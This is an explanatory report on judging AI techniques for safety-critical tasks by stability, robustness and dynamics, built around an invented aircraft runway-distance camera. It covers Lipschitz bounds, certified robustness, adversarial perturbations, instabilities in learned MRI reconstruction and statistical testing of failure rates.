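# Stability, robustness to small data changes and dynamics as tests of whether an AI technique suits a safety-critical task

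## What do engineers mean by stability, robustness and a dynamic problem?

Engineers look for stability and robustness in a system before they let anyone's safety depend on it. Roughly, a stable system gives nearly the same answer when its circumstances change a little, and a robust one keeps working acceptably when they turn bad. A dynamic problem keeps changing while the system works on it. These ideas are older than artificial intelligence (AI), but neural networks in particular have made them harder to define precisely, because the people who build a neural network do not write out the rule it uses to reach an answer.

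A task is safety-critical if a wrong or late output can lead to death, injury or serious damage. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, lists flight control, anti-lock brakes, ventilators and the emergency shutdown of reactors among its examples. The report treats safety as a matter of degree. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe if its risk is below what society will tolerate in that setting. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft can differ between an airline and an air force.

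In *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues put the tolerable risk for the most critical systems at about one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation, or one in roughly 114,000 years. They contrast this with the 99% accuracy that is considered excellent in ordinary AI work. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since not every wrong answer is dangerous, but a device that gives ten answers a second and gets 1% of them wrong makes a mistake every ten seconds on average.

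### Training a model, and saying where it should work

In supervised learning, developers collect examples and attach the right answer, or label, to each. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights, in a neural network) until the outputs come close to the labels. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, describe how the examples are usually divided. Developers use training data to fit the weights and validation data to choose settings such as the learning rate. They hold back test data to estimate how large the errors will be on new cases. Some choices are random, such as the starting weights and how the examples are divided, and a number called the seed fixes them.

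The finished model then goes into a product, where it computes outputs for unlabelled inputs, a step engineers call inference. The weights usually stay fixed from then on, although some systems continue to learn in service.

A good test result is evidence mainly of how a system performs in conditions like those in the test data. Engineers therefore state an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which they intend the system to work. The safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards are adequate, depends on the ODD. The National Academies committee notes that such an argument succeeds only if the system operates in environments similar to those its designers considered.

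ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard on the robustness of neural networks from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), uses a similar concept called the "intended domain". This is a region within the set of all inputs that a system could in theory receive. An ODD is described by conditions such as daylight and visibility, whereas an intended domain consists of data, so somebody has to translate between them. The draft's top-down method does this by breaking the domain into parts. For a self-driving vehicle, these would be weather, lighting and road conditions, and the developers would derive the disturbances to test from each.

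### Four questions about one camera

In an invented example, a camera in the nose of an aircraft photographs the runway during the final approach, and a neural network uses each picture to estimate the distance in metres to the start of the landing surface. The developers trained the network on 50,000 pictures from approaches to twelve airports between April and September, and used satellite positioning to label them. The operational design domain (ODD) covers paved runways between 300 metres and 3 kilometres away, by day, with visibility of at least 5 kilometres. The typical error on the test pictures is 15 metres.

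A finished system has input stability if its output changes little when its input changes a little. Sensor noise makes two pictures of the same scene, taken an instant apart, differ slightly in pixel brightness. If the network's estimate falls from 1,500 to 1,380 metres between them, the network lacks input stability. The noise is an example of a perturbation, a specified change to the data. Replacing a training example or rewording an instruction to a language model is also a perturbation.

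A procedure has training stability if it would produce nearly the same network from a slightly different training set, or from the same set with a different random seed. For example, the network would have changed little if bad weather had cancelled one of the data-gathering flights and the developers had trained without its 300 pictures. Examining the finished camera can't show whether this is true. The developers have to train again and compare, or find a mathematical argument about the procedure. Two networks could both have a typical error of 15 metres and yet disagree by 100 metres about a runway in low sun, in which case the answer there depends on which flights took place.

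The problem is dynamic if the estimate feeds back into the flight path. An error in a number that only appears on a screen does not affect the camera's next picture. But if the autopilot uses the number to follow the usual three-degree descent, an estimate that is 100 metres too short makes it aim about 5 metres too low, and the camera takes its next picture from that lower position. Because each input now depends on the last output, the system needs closed-loop stability, which means that after a gust or a bad estimate the aircraft should return to its intended path or stay near it.

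Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in the relation between those data and the right answer. Next winter, snow may change the estimator's data by hiding the painted markings. The developers have no winter pictures, although their ODD does not exclude a clear, snowy afternoon. The relation changes if an airport moves the start of its landing surface 200 metres along the tarmac. A network that has learned to judge distance from the hangars alongside will then receive a familiar picture with a different right answer. A change in the mix of conditions can also matter. In an example from the ISO draft, a speech recogniser built for equal numbers of men and women is used by an audience that is 80% male, and its overall performance shifts even though it was built for both male and female speakers.

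In a dynamic problem, the data, goals or conditions change while the system works (drift), or the system's next input depends on its last output (feedback). The runway camera is subject to both, but the two are independent. A medical classifier that only advises a doctor may have drift with hardly any feedback, and a controller in a sealed laboratory may have constant feedback and no drift.

### Competing definitions

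The specialist literature does not use these words consistently.

| Source of the usage | Stability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation guidance | Concerns small, expected fluctuations | Concerns adverse conditions |
| ISO draft | Unchanged output under specified perturbations of the input | Maintaining the level of performance under any circumstances |
| Freiesleben and Grote | An ingredient of robustness | Relative stability of a target under interventions on a modifier |
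| Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues, following earlier work | No separate entry in their list of properties | Performing the intended function despite abnormal or unknown inputs |
| Control theory | Returning to, or staying near, an intended state after a disturbance | Keeping that property when the model of the controlled machine is inexact |

ISO's definition of stability fits a classifier well, since a classifier should still recognise a stop sign when noise is added to the picture. It fits the runway camera less well, because an estimate in metres will nearly always change slightly, and some small changes in the picture should change it. If the aircraft has come ten metres closer, the estimate should fall by ten metres. Under the draft, "maintaining performance" may mean either an unchanged output or a change within a limit, and whoever specifies the test chooses which.

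No system can meet the draft's definition of robustness if it is taken literally, because none performs equally well under any circumstances. Freiesleben and Grote cite the no-free-lunch theorems, mathematical results according to which there are always some conditions where a model does worse. The draft deals with this by distinguishing in-domain robustness from robustness outside the domain. For a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, background chatter and a poor microphone test in-domain robustness, while Austrian German tests robustness outside the domain. A developer may want to know how well the system handles Austrian German without promising any level of performance on it.

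Freiesleben and Grote's own definition is more exact, and much wider. It has four parts: a target *T* that should hold steady, a modifier *M* that may change, a domain *D* of changes to consider, and a tolerance *α*. The target is robust if

*d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ *α* for every *m* in *D*,

where *d* measures how far the target has moved and "do" means that somebody sets the modifier to the value *m*, or imagines setting it, instead of waiting for it to vary. For the camera, *T* could be the distance estimate, *M* the picture, *D* every change of at most two brightness levels per pixel, and *α* 20 metres. That would be a claim about input stability. If *M* is the training set, the same formula expresses training stability, and if *T* is the average error and *M* the season, it expresses something close to what an aviation engineer means by robustness.

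So the formula works best as a template for stating a claim. Nobody can yet test the claim "The camera is robust", because it leaves all four places blank. As a definition of robustness, however, the formula groups together failures that have different causes and remedies. This report uses the narrower aviation sense, which is better for choosing a technique. In that sense, robustness means acceptable performance under adverse conditions, including rare, unfamiliar and deliberately chosen inputs. Glare on the lens would test it, and so would a pattern painted beside the runway to fool the network. Small everyday changes come under input stability or training stability.

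Two more terms describe how strong a stability claim is. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the output by more than a stated amount. This is stronger evidence than a long run of tests in which the output never changed by more than that amount.

In control theory, stability is a property of the whole loop of aircraft, autopilot and estimator. A steady estimator whose answers arrive a second late can make an aircraft weave, while a jittery one may do no harm if the aircraft is too heavy to follow the jitter. Nabney, Paven and colleagues observe in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, a joint project of Aston University and the safety assessor Lloyd's Register, that engineers can prove the stability of a linear controller for a linear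 system. But a real machine is only approximately linear, and engineers estimate its model from data, so the proof no longer strictly applies. They compensate with wide safety margins. Safety-critical systems therefore relied on approximations before they used neural networks.

### Accuracy, generalisation and repeatability

Input stability is separate from accuracy, which is how close the output is to the right answer. A camera that reported 1,500 metres for every picture would have perfect input stability but would be useless. Freiesleben and Grote therefore hold that it makes sense to ask about a model's robustness only once the model performs well enough under ordinary conditions.

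Generalisation is performance on data that the model has not seen. In the strict sense, the unseen data come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the training data, so a model that generalises well can still fail when conditions change. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model for diagnosing eye disease in diabetics that matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thai clinics, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light.

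Repeatability means that the same program, data and seed produce the same result. Nabney and colleagues asked developers to record their seeds for this reason. A network with fixed weights will normally give exactly the same output for the same picture, which is easy to mistake for stability. The network may still be unstable, consistently giving 1,500 metres for one picture and 1,380 for a slightly noisier copy.

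Measures of uncertainty weight each scenario by how likely it is, whereas a robustness claim, as Freiesleben and Grote define it, treats every scenario in its domain alike. This difference matters for safety. If one pattern of glare shifts the camera's estimate by 400 metres but appears only once in 10,000 approaches, it barely affects the expected error, yet it refutes any claim of a 20-metre tolerance over a domain that includes glare.

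### How the questions arose

Engineers were asking whether a problem changes over time well before neural networks became the main concern. In the early 1980s the leading AI technique was the expert system, a program that applies knowledge gathered from human specialists. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) matched program designs to kinds of problem. The simplest design required reliable, unchanging input data and a set of possible solutions small enough to search completely. The paper then relaxed these assumptions one at a time and gave a more sophisticated design for each case. It thus treated change over time as a reason to choose one technique over another. Its requirement for reliable data is not quite a test of sensitivity, because it concerns whether the data contain errors, not how far an error moves the answer.

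Prerau (1985) later gave similar advice in *Selection of an Appropriate Domain for an Expert System*, listing desirable attributes that a team at GTE Laboratories had used to screen possible applications. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) also recommended one quick style of programming for small knowledge bases that seldom needed changing. Their example was Dendral, a program that worked out chemical structures from spectral data using rules of interpretation that hardly changed.

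Aircraft engineers had their own guide by the late 1990s, the NASA-funded study *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation* (Broderick, 1997). It compared six families of AI methods with five groups of cockpit and flight-control tasks, and put a dot wherever someone had already made the pairing work. A dot is evidence that a pairing is feasible, but not evidence about its sensitivity. Broderick also concluded that neural networks needed a new verification framework, and outlined one for a neural flight controller that NASA planned to fly on an F-15.

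Nabney and colleagues wrote guidelines for assessors that came closer to the modern questions. They noted that most neural networks rest on the assumption that the source of the data does not change with time, and recommended checking this by monitoring inputs for novelty. They tried the guidelines on a commercial product that classified sleep from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The developers had tested it thoroughly, with 7,200 samples, but nobody had analysed how a different make of recorder would affect the results. The product also tended to label unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and it had no monitor to detect such data.

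Such findings help explain why neural networks stayed out of the most critical roles. Kurd and Kelly reported in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that in medicine, industrial control and defence the networks served only as advisers, because no one had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. Developers could show high average performance but could not analyse what function the network computed. Kurd and Kelly proposed as safety criteria that a network should compute the intended function, behave predictably and repeatably as it learns, tolerate faulty inputs, and never produce a hazardous output. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues cite industrial and railway standards among the sources that did not recommend AI techniques for safety-critical use, and as late as 2023 they found no generally accepted method for developing safety-critical systems that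 use AI.

One restriction that Kurd and Kelly discussed was to let a network learn during development but not in service. This removes a difficulty for verification, because the usual methods assume a static system and, as Wang points out, their results are likely to become invalid once the system learns something new. However, the system's surroundings can still change. The National Academies committee observes that traditional learning algorithms also assume an unchanging distribution of inputs and break down when it changes, which it always does in real applications. For example, a runway camera system with frozen weights will process images in January the same way it did in its September tests, even if snow has changed how the runway looks.

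## Why can a small change in the input change the answer?

Suppose a little sensor noise changes the runway camera's distance estimate from 1,500 to 1,380 metres. The image may contain too little information about the distance, in which case any method would be sensitive to the noise. Or the network may add sensitivity that a better method would avoid. Engineers need to know which, because a different technique helps only in the second case.

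### Sensitivity that belongs to the problem

Early in the twentieth century, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set three conditions for a well-posed problem. A solution must exist, there must be only one, and it must depend continuously on the data, which means that a small enough change in the data keeps the change in the solution below any chosen positive limit. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

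A well-posed problem can still be very sensitive, because "small enough" may be far smaller than the noise. Take the equations

*x* + *y* = 2
*x* + 1.001*y* = 2.001

Their solution is *x* = 1, *y* = 1. If 2.001 becomes 2.002, subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.001*y* = 0.002, and the solution jumps to *x* = 0, *y* = 2. Both answers are exact. The equations describe two nearly parallel lines, so a slight shift in one moves the crossing point a long way.

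The condition number is the largest factor by which a small relative change in the data can grow into a relative change in the solution. For these equations it is about 4,000, with changes measured by Euclidean (straight-line) length. In the example, the data change by about one part in 2,800 and the solution changes by 100% of its length. That is growth by a factor of about 2,800, so the example isn't quite the worst case.

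No algorithm can remove this sensitivity, because the exact solution has it. Engineers can, however, change the problem by measuring more precisely, adding another measurement, or computing a quantity that the data determine well, such as the sum *x* + *y*, which is 2 in both cases.

The runway camera has a similar difficulty. Suppose it judged distance only from the apparent width of a 45-metre-wide runway, which covers 300 pixels from 300 metres away and 30 pixels from 3 kilometres away. A one-pixel error would change the nearer estimate by 1 metre and the farther one by about 100 metres. A good algorithm can use other clues in the picture to reduce the pixel error, but a network that is more sensitive at long range isn't necessarily badly built.

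A classifier's output has to jump wherever one label gives way to another, so a small change to an input near such a jump can change the answer. For this reason, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity, applies its mathematics to the scores behind the labels. The jumps matter less often when typical inputs lie far from them, which depends partly on the classes themselves. In *On the Conditions for Domain Stability for Machine Learning*, Pedroza (2024) calls an input stable if every input within some distance of it has the same label, and proves that if members of one class lie arbitrarily close to every possible input, no input in any other class is stable. The paper's example is a classifier that has to separate rational from irrational numbers.

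Real classes are rarely so intermixed. The definition also accepts any distance above zero, however small, so it gives a designer no usable tolerance. Checking that the classes in a specification are separable is still worthwhile before blaming the model. If the specification requires a camera to distinguish a damp runway from a wet one, some pictures will lie on the border whatever technique the developers use.

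### Slope and margin

For the sensitivity of the technique itself, the basic measure is the Lipschitz constant. For a function *f*, it is the smallest number *L* for which

|*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*)| ≤ *L* × |*a* − *b*|

for every pair of inputs *a* and *b*. Unlike the condition number, it compares absolute changes. It also covers all inputs at once, so a single steep place sets its value.

The margin is the distance between a classifier's score and the point where the label would change. With several classes, it is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. When the margin is large and the Lipschitz constant is small, only a large change in the input can change the label.

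A classifier with two inputs might compute the score 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 5 and answer "yes" if the score is positive. At the input (1, 1), the score is 2. The score's Lipschitz constant is the length of the weight vector (3, 4), which is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The answer therefore stays "yes" for any input change with a Euclidean length below 2/5 = 0.4. The change of length 0.4 that lowers the score most reduces *x*₁ by 0.24 and *x*₂ by 0.32, which brings the score to zero.

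A specification may instead limit the change in each input separately. The worst case is then to lower both inputs by the same amount *e*, which lowers the score by 7*e*. The tolerance is therefore 2/7, or about 0.29, in each input. Both 0.4 and 0.29 are correct for the same classifier at the same point, so a tolerance means little unless its author states how to measure the change.

The margin alone is equally uninformative, since multiplying all the scores by 100 makes it 100 times as large. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one small photograph. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but a change to the input of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. The other network, built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, was guaranteed to keep its label for changes up to 0.24. With several classes, the guaranteed Euclidean distance is the margin divided by (√2 × *L*),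 where the √2 accounts for one score falling while another rises. The second network's margin must therefore have been only about 0.34.

If the model is wrong about a picture, such a certificate guarantees only that it is equally wrong about all the neighbouring ones.

### Why chosen perturbations do more than random ones

Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and every input changes by an amount *e*. If all the changes push the score in the same direction, they move it by 10,000 × 0.1 × *e* = 1,000*e*. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change, most of them cancel. The typical total then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so the score moves by about √10,000 × 0.1 × *e* = 10*e*. The inputs change by the same amount in both cases, but the score moves 100 times as far when all the changes push it in the same direction.

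With a margin of 2, the chosen change can alter the answer with an *e* of only 0.002. If the inputs are pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, that is about half of one brightness level in an ordinary digital picture. Random changes of the same size typically move the score by 0.02. A classifier can therefore cope with visible noise and still fail under a change that nobody can see. The gap between the effects of chosen and random changes widens as the number of inputs grows.

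Engineers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. To find one, a program calculates how the output responds to each input and then moves each one in the harmful direction. Brau and colleagues write that such perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

The analysis doesn't assume that anyone intends harm, so adversarial examples matter even when a system has no attackers. In the 10,000-input model, a slightly shorter exposure that darkened every pixel by 0.002 would do exactly as much harm as an attacker. Real networks have weights of both signs, so the effects of a uniform darkening would largely cancel out. But dirt on a lens, vibration and image compression all produce patterned errors, and some pattern may line up with the weights. A test with independent random noise gives no information about whether one will.

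### How layers multiply sensitivity

In a deep network, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the factors by which the layers magnify a change multiply. Ten layers that can each double a change could together magnify it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a safe upper limit on the whole network's magnification and is easy to compute.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often much higher than the network's true constant, because different layers may stretch different directions most. Suppose that one layer doubles horizontal changes and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every change as it was, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product is 4. Over many layers, the excess can become so large that the guaranteed distance shrinks to almost nothing.

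Attention layers, the central component of the transformer networks behind language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Each layer uses its input to compute the weights it then applies to that input, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the inputs grow. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified against input changes comparable in size to those certified for convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

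### Networks with a built-in limit

Designers can avoid loose estimates by preventing every layer from magnifying changes, which keeps the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants at or below 1. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch any vector. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects vectors, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The operations between these layers usually don't magnify changes either, and the most common one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never does.

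Designers can obtain such matrices by penalizing any departure from orthogonality during training. This is easy to add to an existing procedure, but the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal, so the limit isn't strict. They can also use a fixed formula to compute the network's matrix from the numbers that training adjusts, so that any values of those numbers give a matrix that does not stretch. The simplest formula divides a matrix by its largest stretching factor. A newer approach starts with orthogonal matrices and takes only training steps that keep them orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this approach to train networks with up to two billion weights.

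A limit on the slope is no use if the margins are tiny, so developers also choose a training objective that rewards wide margins. They measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which it can guarantee the label out to a given distance, or radius. Hu and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a larger and harder collection:

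| Test | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% at radius 36/255, 43.3% at 108/255 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network and extra computer-generated training pictures | 92.7% | 81.7% at 36/255, 55.8% at 108/255 |
| ImageNet, trained for a small radius | 57.0% | 41.2% at 36/255 |
| ImageNet, trained for a large radius | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 |

A radius of 36/255 is small, covering a change of 36 brightness levels in one colour value of one pixel, or of about two-thirds of a level in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. The networks give up some ordinary accuracy for this protection. Networks without a limit have long exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on ImageNet. The two ImageNet rows give a cleaner comparison because both networks have the same design. Making the radius seven times as large lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points.

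It isn't clear how much of this drawback is unavoidable. Brau and colleagues report proofs that some designs with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any function with that constant, at least when there is a single output. So the limit doesn't obviously make the networks too inflexible for the task. More data also helps, but one study they cite found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added only about 5% to certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues decline to rank the constructions, because the best choice depends on the available computing power and the radius.

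The guarantee also depends on the program that computes it. One common method estimates a matrix's largest stretching factor with values that rise toward it, so stopping early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and overstates the safe distance. Brau and colleagues cite a case in which a flawed program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as robust at a radius within which researchers had found adversarial examples.

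For the runway camera, the designers would have to set the limit at least as high as the sensitivity of the problem. If the images at 2,900 and 3,000 metres differ only by one pixel in the runway's apparent width, a network that cannot change its output by 100 metres in response will get at least one of the two distances wrong.

### Trees, rules and lookup tables

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the runway is at least 40 pixels wide, and returns a fixed answer at the end of each path. Simple if-then rules and lookup tables behave much the same way. In all three, the output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

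A table might give 2,600 metres for any apparent runway width from 30 up to 40 pixels, and 2,000 metres from 40 up to 50. If noise moves the width from 39.9 to 40 pixels, the table's answer falls by 600 metres, while a smooth formula's answer would fall only from 2,256 to 2,250 metres. If noise moved the width from 35 to 35.1 pixels, the table's answer would not change.

The table's advantage is that engineers can list every threshold and the size of every jump before the system enters service. They can do the same for a tree, and the list guarantees that the answer stays the same if no input moves as far as the nearest threshold on its path. Engineers can also soften the jumps by interpolating between entries or averaging many trees. In an average of 100 trees, a jump in one tree changes the answer by only a hundredth as much.

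A neural network's score changes continuously rather than in jumps, but nobody knows in advance where it changes steeply. If the designers turn the score into a yes-or-no decision, the output still jumps. So neither tables nor neural networks are more stable in general. A table may suit a task in which engineers can keep the inputs away from its known thresholds, while a smooth model is the more natural choice for a quantity that varies continuously.

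### Image reconstruction as a test case

Medical imaging is an unusually good field for separating the two sources of sensitivity, because neural networks there compete with classical methods that have mathematical guarantees of stability. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner takes measurements *y* = *Ax*, where *x* is the unknown image and the matrix *A* describes the scanner. A program then has to recover *x* from *y*, which mathematicians call an inverse problem.

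To shorten the scan, operators take fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Many different images then fit the same data, so the problem fails Hadamard's condition of a single solution. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains that this would be true even without noise, and that the program needs some prior assumption about the image. Classical methods commonly assume that the image is sparse, meaning that a few numbers can describe it in a suitable mathematical form. A neural network takes its assumptions from training images.

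In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six networks, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT). They used an algorithm to search for tiny changes to the image or measurements that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible. They also inserted small details that the networks had not seen, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether these appeared in the reconstruction. Finally, they gave the networks more measurements than in training, which should improve the picture.

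| Network | Tiny chosen perturbations | Small added details | Extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI (heart) | Severe false features | Preserved | Better picture |
| AUTOMAP (brain) | Severe distortion | Preserved | Design does not accept them |
| MRI-VN (knee) | Severe false features | Partly lost | No improvement |
| Med 50 (CT) | Less unstable, but severe false features | – | Worse picture |
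| Ell 50 (CT, trained only on ellipses) | – | Lost completely | Worse picture |
| DAGAN (brain) | – | Badly blurred | Worse picture |

A dash means that the main article gives no result for that combination. Networks that were very stable in one respect tended to be very unstable in another. Classical methods given the same perturbed data did not produce the false features, which suggests that the measurements still contained the necessary information and that the sensitivity came from the networks. However, the search chose each perturbation to harm a network, so the comparison did not test how classical methods would handle perturbations chosen to harm them.

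It also left open how often such failures occur in a hospital. Antun and colleagues acknowledged that large statistical tests might show that they are rare. But a false feature remained when they added random noise a quarter as large as the harmful perturbation. This suggests that harmful perturbations fill a region, so the chance of meeting one is above zero. That chance could still be tiny, as the example with 10,000 inputs shows.

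In *The troublesome kernel* (2020), Gottschling, Antun and colleagues explained that instability can arise when a scanner produces similar measurements for very different images. Suppose that two images are 10 units apart, but their measurements differ by only 0.1. A method that reconstructs each image to within 1 unit must produce outputs at least 8 units apart. The output then changes at least 80 times as much as the measurements, so the method's Lipschitz constant is at least 80. Even with better training, the method can be more stable than this only if its error on at least one of the images exceeds 1 unit.

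Two clearly different images that produce almost the same scanner data are harmless if one of them would never occur in a patient. Classical methods use the sparsity assumption to rule out such images. With suitable measurements, two clearly different sparse images can't produce almost the same data, so a method that handles only sparse images can be both accurate and stable.

That raises the question of why training so often misses stable solutions where they exist. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, proved that the existence of a good network does not guarantee any way of computing it. For any whole number *K* above 2, they constructed a class of reconstruction problems with low condition numbers in which good networks exist but

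- no training algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can produce a network accurate to *K* digits with a probability above one half;
- an algorithm can reach *K* − 1 digits, but may need any amount of training data;
- an algorithm can reach *K* − 2 digits with a fixed number of training examples.

The algorithms can read the data to any precision they request, but never exactly. The theorem concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show that a particular MRI network must fail. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) contains a related result for classifiers. For many simple problems, training a network of fixed design produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist.

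Colbrook and colleagues also built stable networks, called FIRENETs, in which groups of layers carry out the steps of a classical sparse-reconstruction algorithm. If the image is nearly sparse and the scanner's measurements meet a technical condition, the error is at most a fixed multiple of the measurement error, plus small terms for the departure from sparsity and the limited number of layers. The researchers then searched for perturbations designed specifically to harm the FIRENETs, tuning the search harder than they had for AUTOMAP. The reconstruction error never grew much beyond the size of the perturbation. A FIRENET is arguably a classical method written as a network, so this result is weak evidence about networks that learn their assumptions from images.

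Other researchers doubted that learned reconstruction was inherently unstable. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, found the idea peculiar, given that accurate and robust algorithms exist for many of these problems. They trained networks on noisy measurements to make the networks more robust. Colbrook and colleagues replied with an experiment in which this training made a network stable, but the network almost erased a detail that had not been in its training set. In a medical scan, such a detail could be a tumour. Their network was trained only on pictures of ellipses, so the experiment doesn't show how much detail a network trained on varied medical images would lose.

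Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) made the most direct comparison with classical methods in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*. They measured the sensitivity of trained networks, untrained networks and classical sparsity-based methods, and concluded that the best learned methods gave better pictures "without compromising robustness". *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, a review, describes the classical methods in that study as prone to the same problems, and the networks as more robust. Antun and colleagues' demonstration that particular networks fail under tiny perturbations still stands, but it is weak evidence that classical methods are safer.

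Theorists have also begun to consider how much accuracy a user demands. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) shows that networks can be very robust relative to the noise when the noise is high, but often can't reach high accuracy when it is very low. Gottschling and colleagues' paper originally had the subtitle "why deep learning for inverse problems is typically unstable". The title of the version published in 2025, as listed in the references of *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), refers instead to hallucinations and an accuracy–stability trade-off in inverse problems, and no longer mentions deep learning.

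Radiologists use "hallucination" for a realistic-looking detail that a reconstruction has wrongly added or removed. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a review of clinical studies, considers hallucination and instability inevitable in many cases of learned reconstruction, and links a higher risk of hallucination to faster scans with fewer measurements. But it recommends similar caution for learned and conventional methods of speeding up a scan. A Lipschitz constant measures only the size of errors, not how dangerous they are. A radiologist may recognise a blur and repeat the scan, but may miss a false detail of the same size that resembles normal anatomy.

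## How is stability to input changes tested or proved?

Designers can limit a network's sensitivity while they build it, but most networks have no such limit, so engineers have to examine the finished system. For the runway camera, they might check the claim that no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel moves the distance estimate by more than 20 metres. They can try many random changes, search for one that violates the claim, or try to prove that none exists. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, testing gives no formal guarantee, statistical methods give one that holds only with some probability, and formal proofs are hard to obtain for large networks.

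### Sampling the expected perturbations

Engineers first describe the disturbances the system will meet, for example by measuring the camera's sensor noise. They then pick a picture at random from the conditions in the operational design domain, add the same kind of noise, and compare the network's estimates with and without it. A difference of more than 20 metres counts as a failure.

If a system's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 0.05. A system that fails in at least 0.1% of cases therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. When a system does pass them all, engineers say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%.

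Showing that a failure rate is below *p* takes roughly 3/*p* trials without a failure, so a rate below one in ten million takes about 30 million. At ten pictures a second, 3,000 trials take five minutes and 30 million take 35 days, which is still feasible on a computer but not in the air. If the tolerable rate is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, the same calculation gives three billion hours without one, or about 342,000 years.

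If the system fails once, engineers need about 4,740 trials instead of 3,000 to support the 0.1% figure. They should choose the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will pass some bad systems.

The trials must also be independent. If all 3,000 pictures come from one sunny approach, they share a runway and a light level, so they are poor evidence about other approaches. The bound covers only the disturbances that the engineers sampled.

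Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, build a measure for classifiers on this kind of test. For each test picture they draw *n* perturbations at random from all those within a stated distance, and count the number *k* that produce a wrong answer. They then calculate the probability of seeing *k* or fewer wrong answers if the failure rate were exactly some tolerated level *κ*:

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *κ*ⁱ (1 − *κ*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

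where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *n*. The picture passes if this probability is at most a chosen error level, such as 0.05. With no failures the sum reduces to (1 − *κ*)ⁿ, as in the camera example. Mu and Lim prefer this exact calculation to the shortcuts in earlier work, one of which estimated the failure rate from only 100 trials. Even a clean run of 100 rules out only rates above about 3%.

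The share of pictures that pass depends on the tolerated level and the error level, so results from different teams are hard to compare. Mu and Lim therefore propose "tower robustness", the probability of a correct answer for a randomly chosen picture with a randomly chosen perturbation. They named it after the tower law, a rule for averaging averages, and derive limits for it from the pass rate. If 95% of pictures pass with a tolerated level of 1% and an error level of 5%, tower robustness is between 85% and 100%. Lowering the error level to 0.1%, which takes more trials per picture, narrows the range to between 94% and 99.95%.

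A single average makes networks easy to rank, but it can hide how failures are spread across pictures. A score of 99% could mean that every picture fails for 1% of perturbations, or that one picture in a hundred fails for all of them, and those pictures might all show the same airport. Random perturbations also rarely align with a network's weights, so even a very long run of tests without a failure is weak evidence about the worst perturbation.

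### Searching for the worst perturbation

Engineers search for the worst case with projected gradient descent, a method also used to find adversarial examples. The program changes every pixel by a small step, perhaps a quarter of a brightness level, in the direction that raises the distance estimate. If a pixel has moved more than two levels from its original value, the program moves it back to that limit. It repeats these steps 20 or 100 times, then starts again from other random points. It also runs the same search to lower the estimate. A variant called the fast gradient sign method takes one large step instead, which needs less computation.

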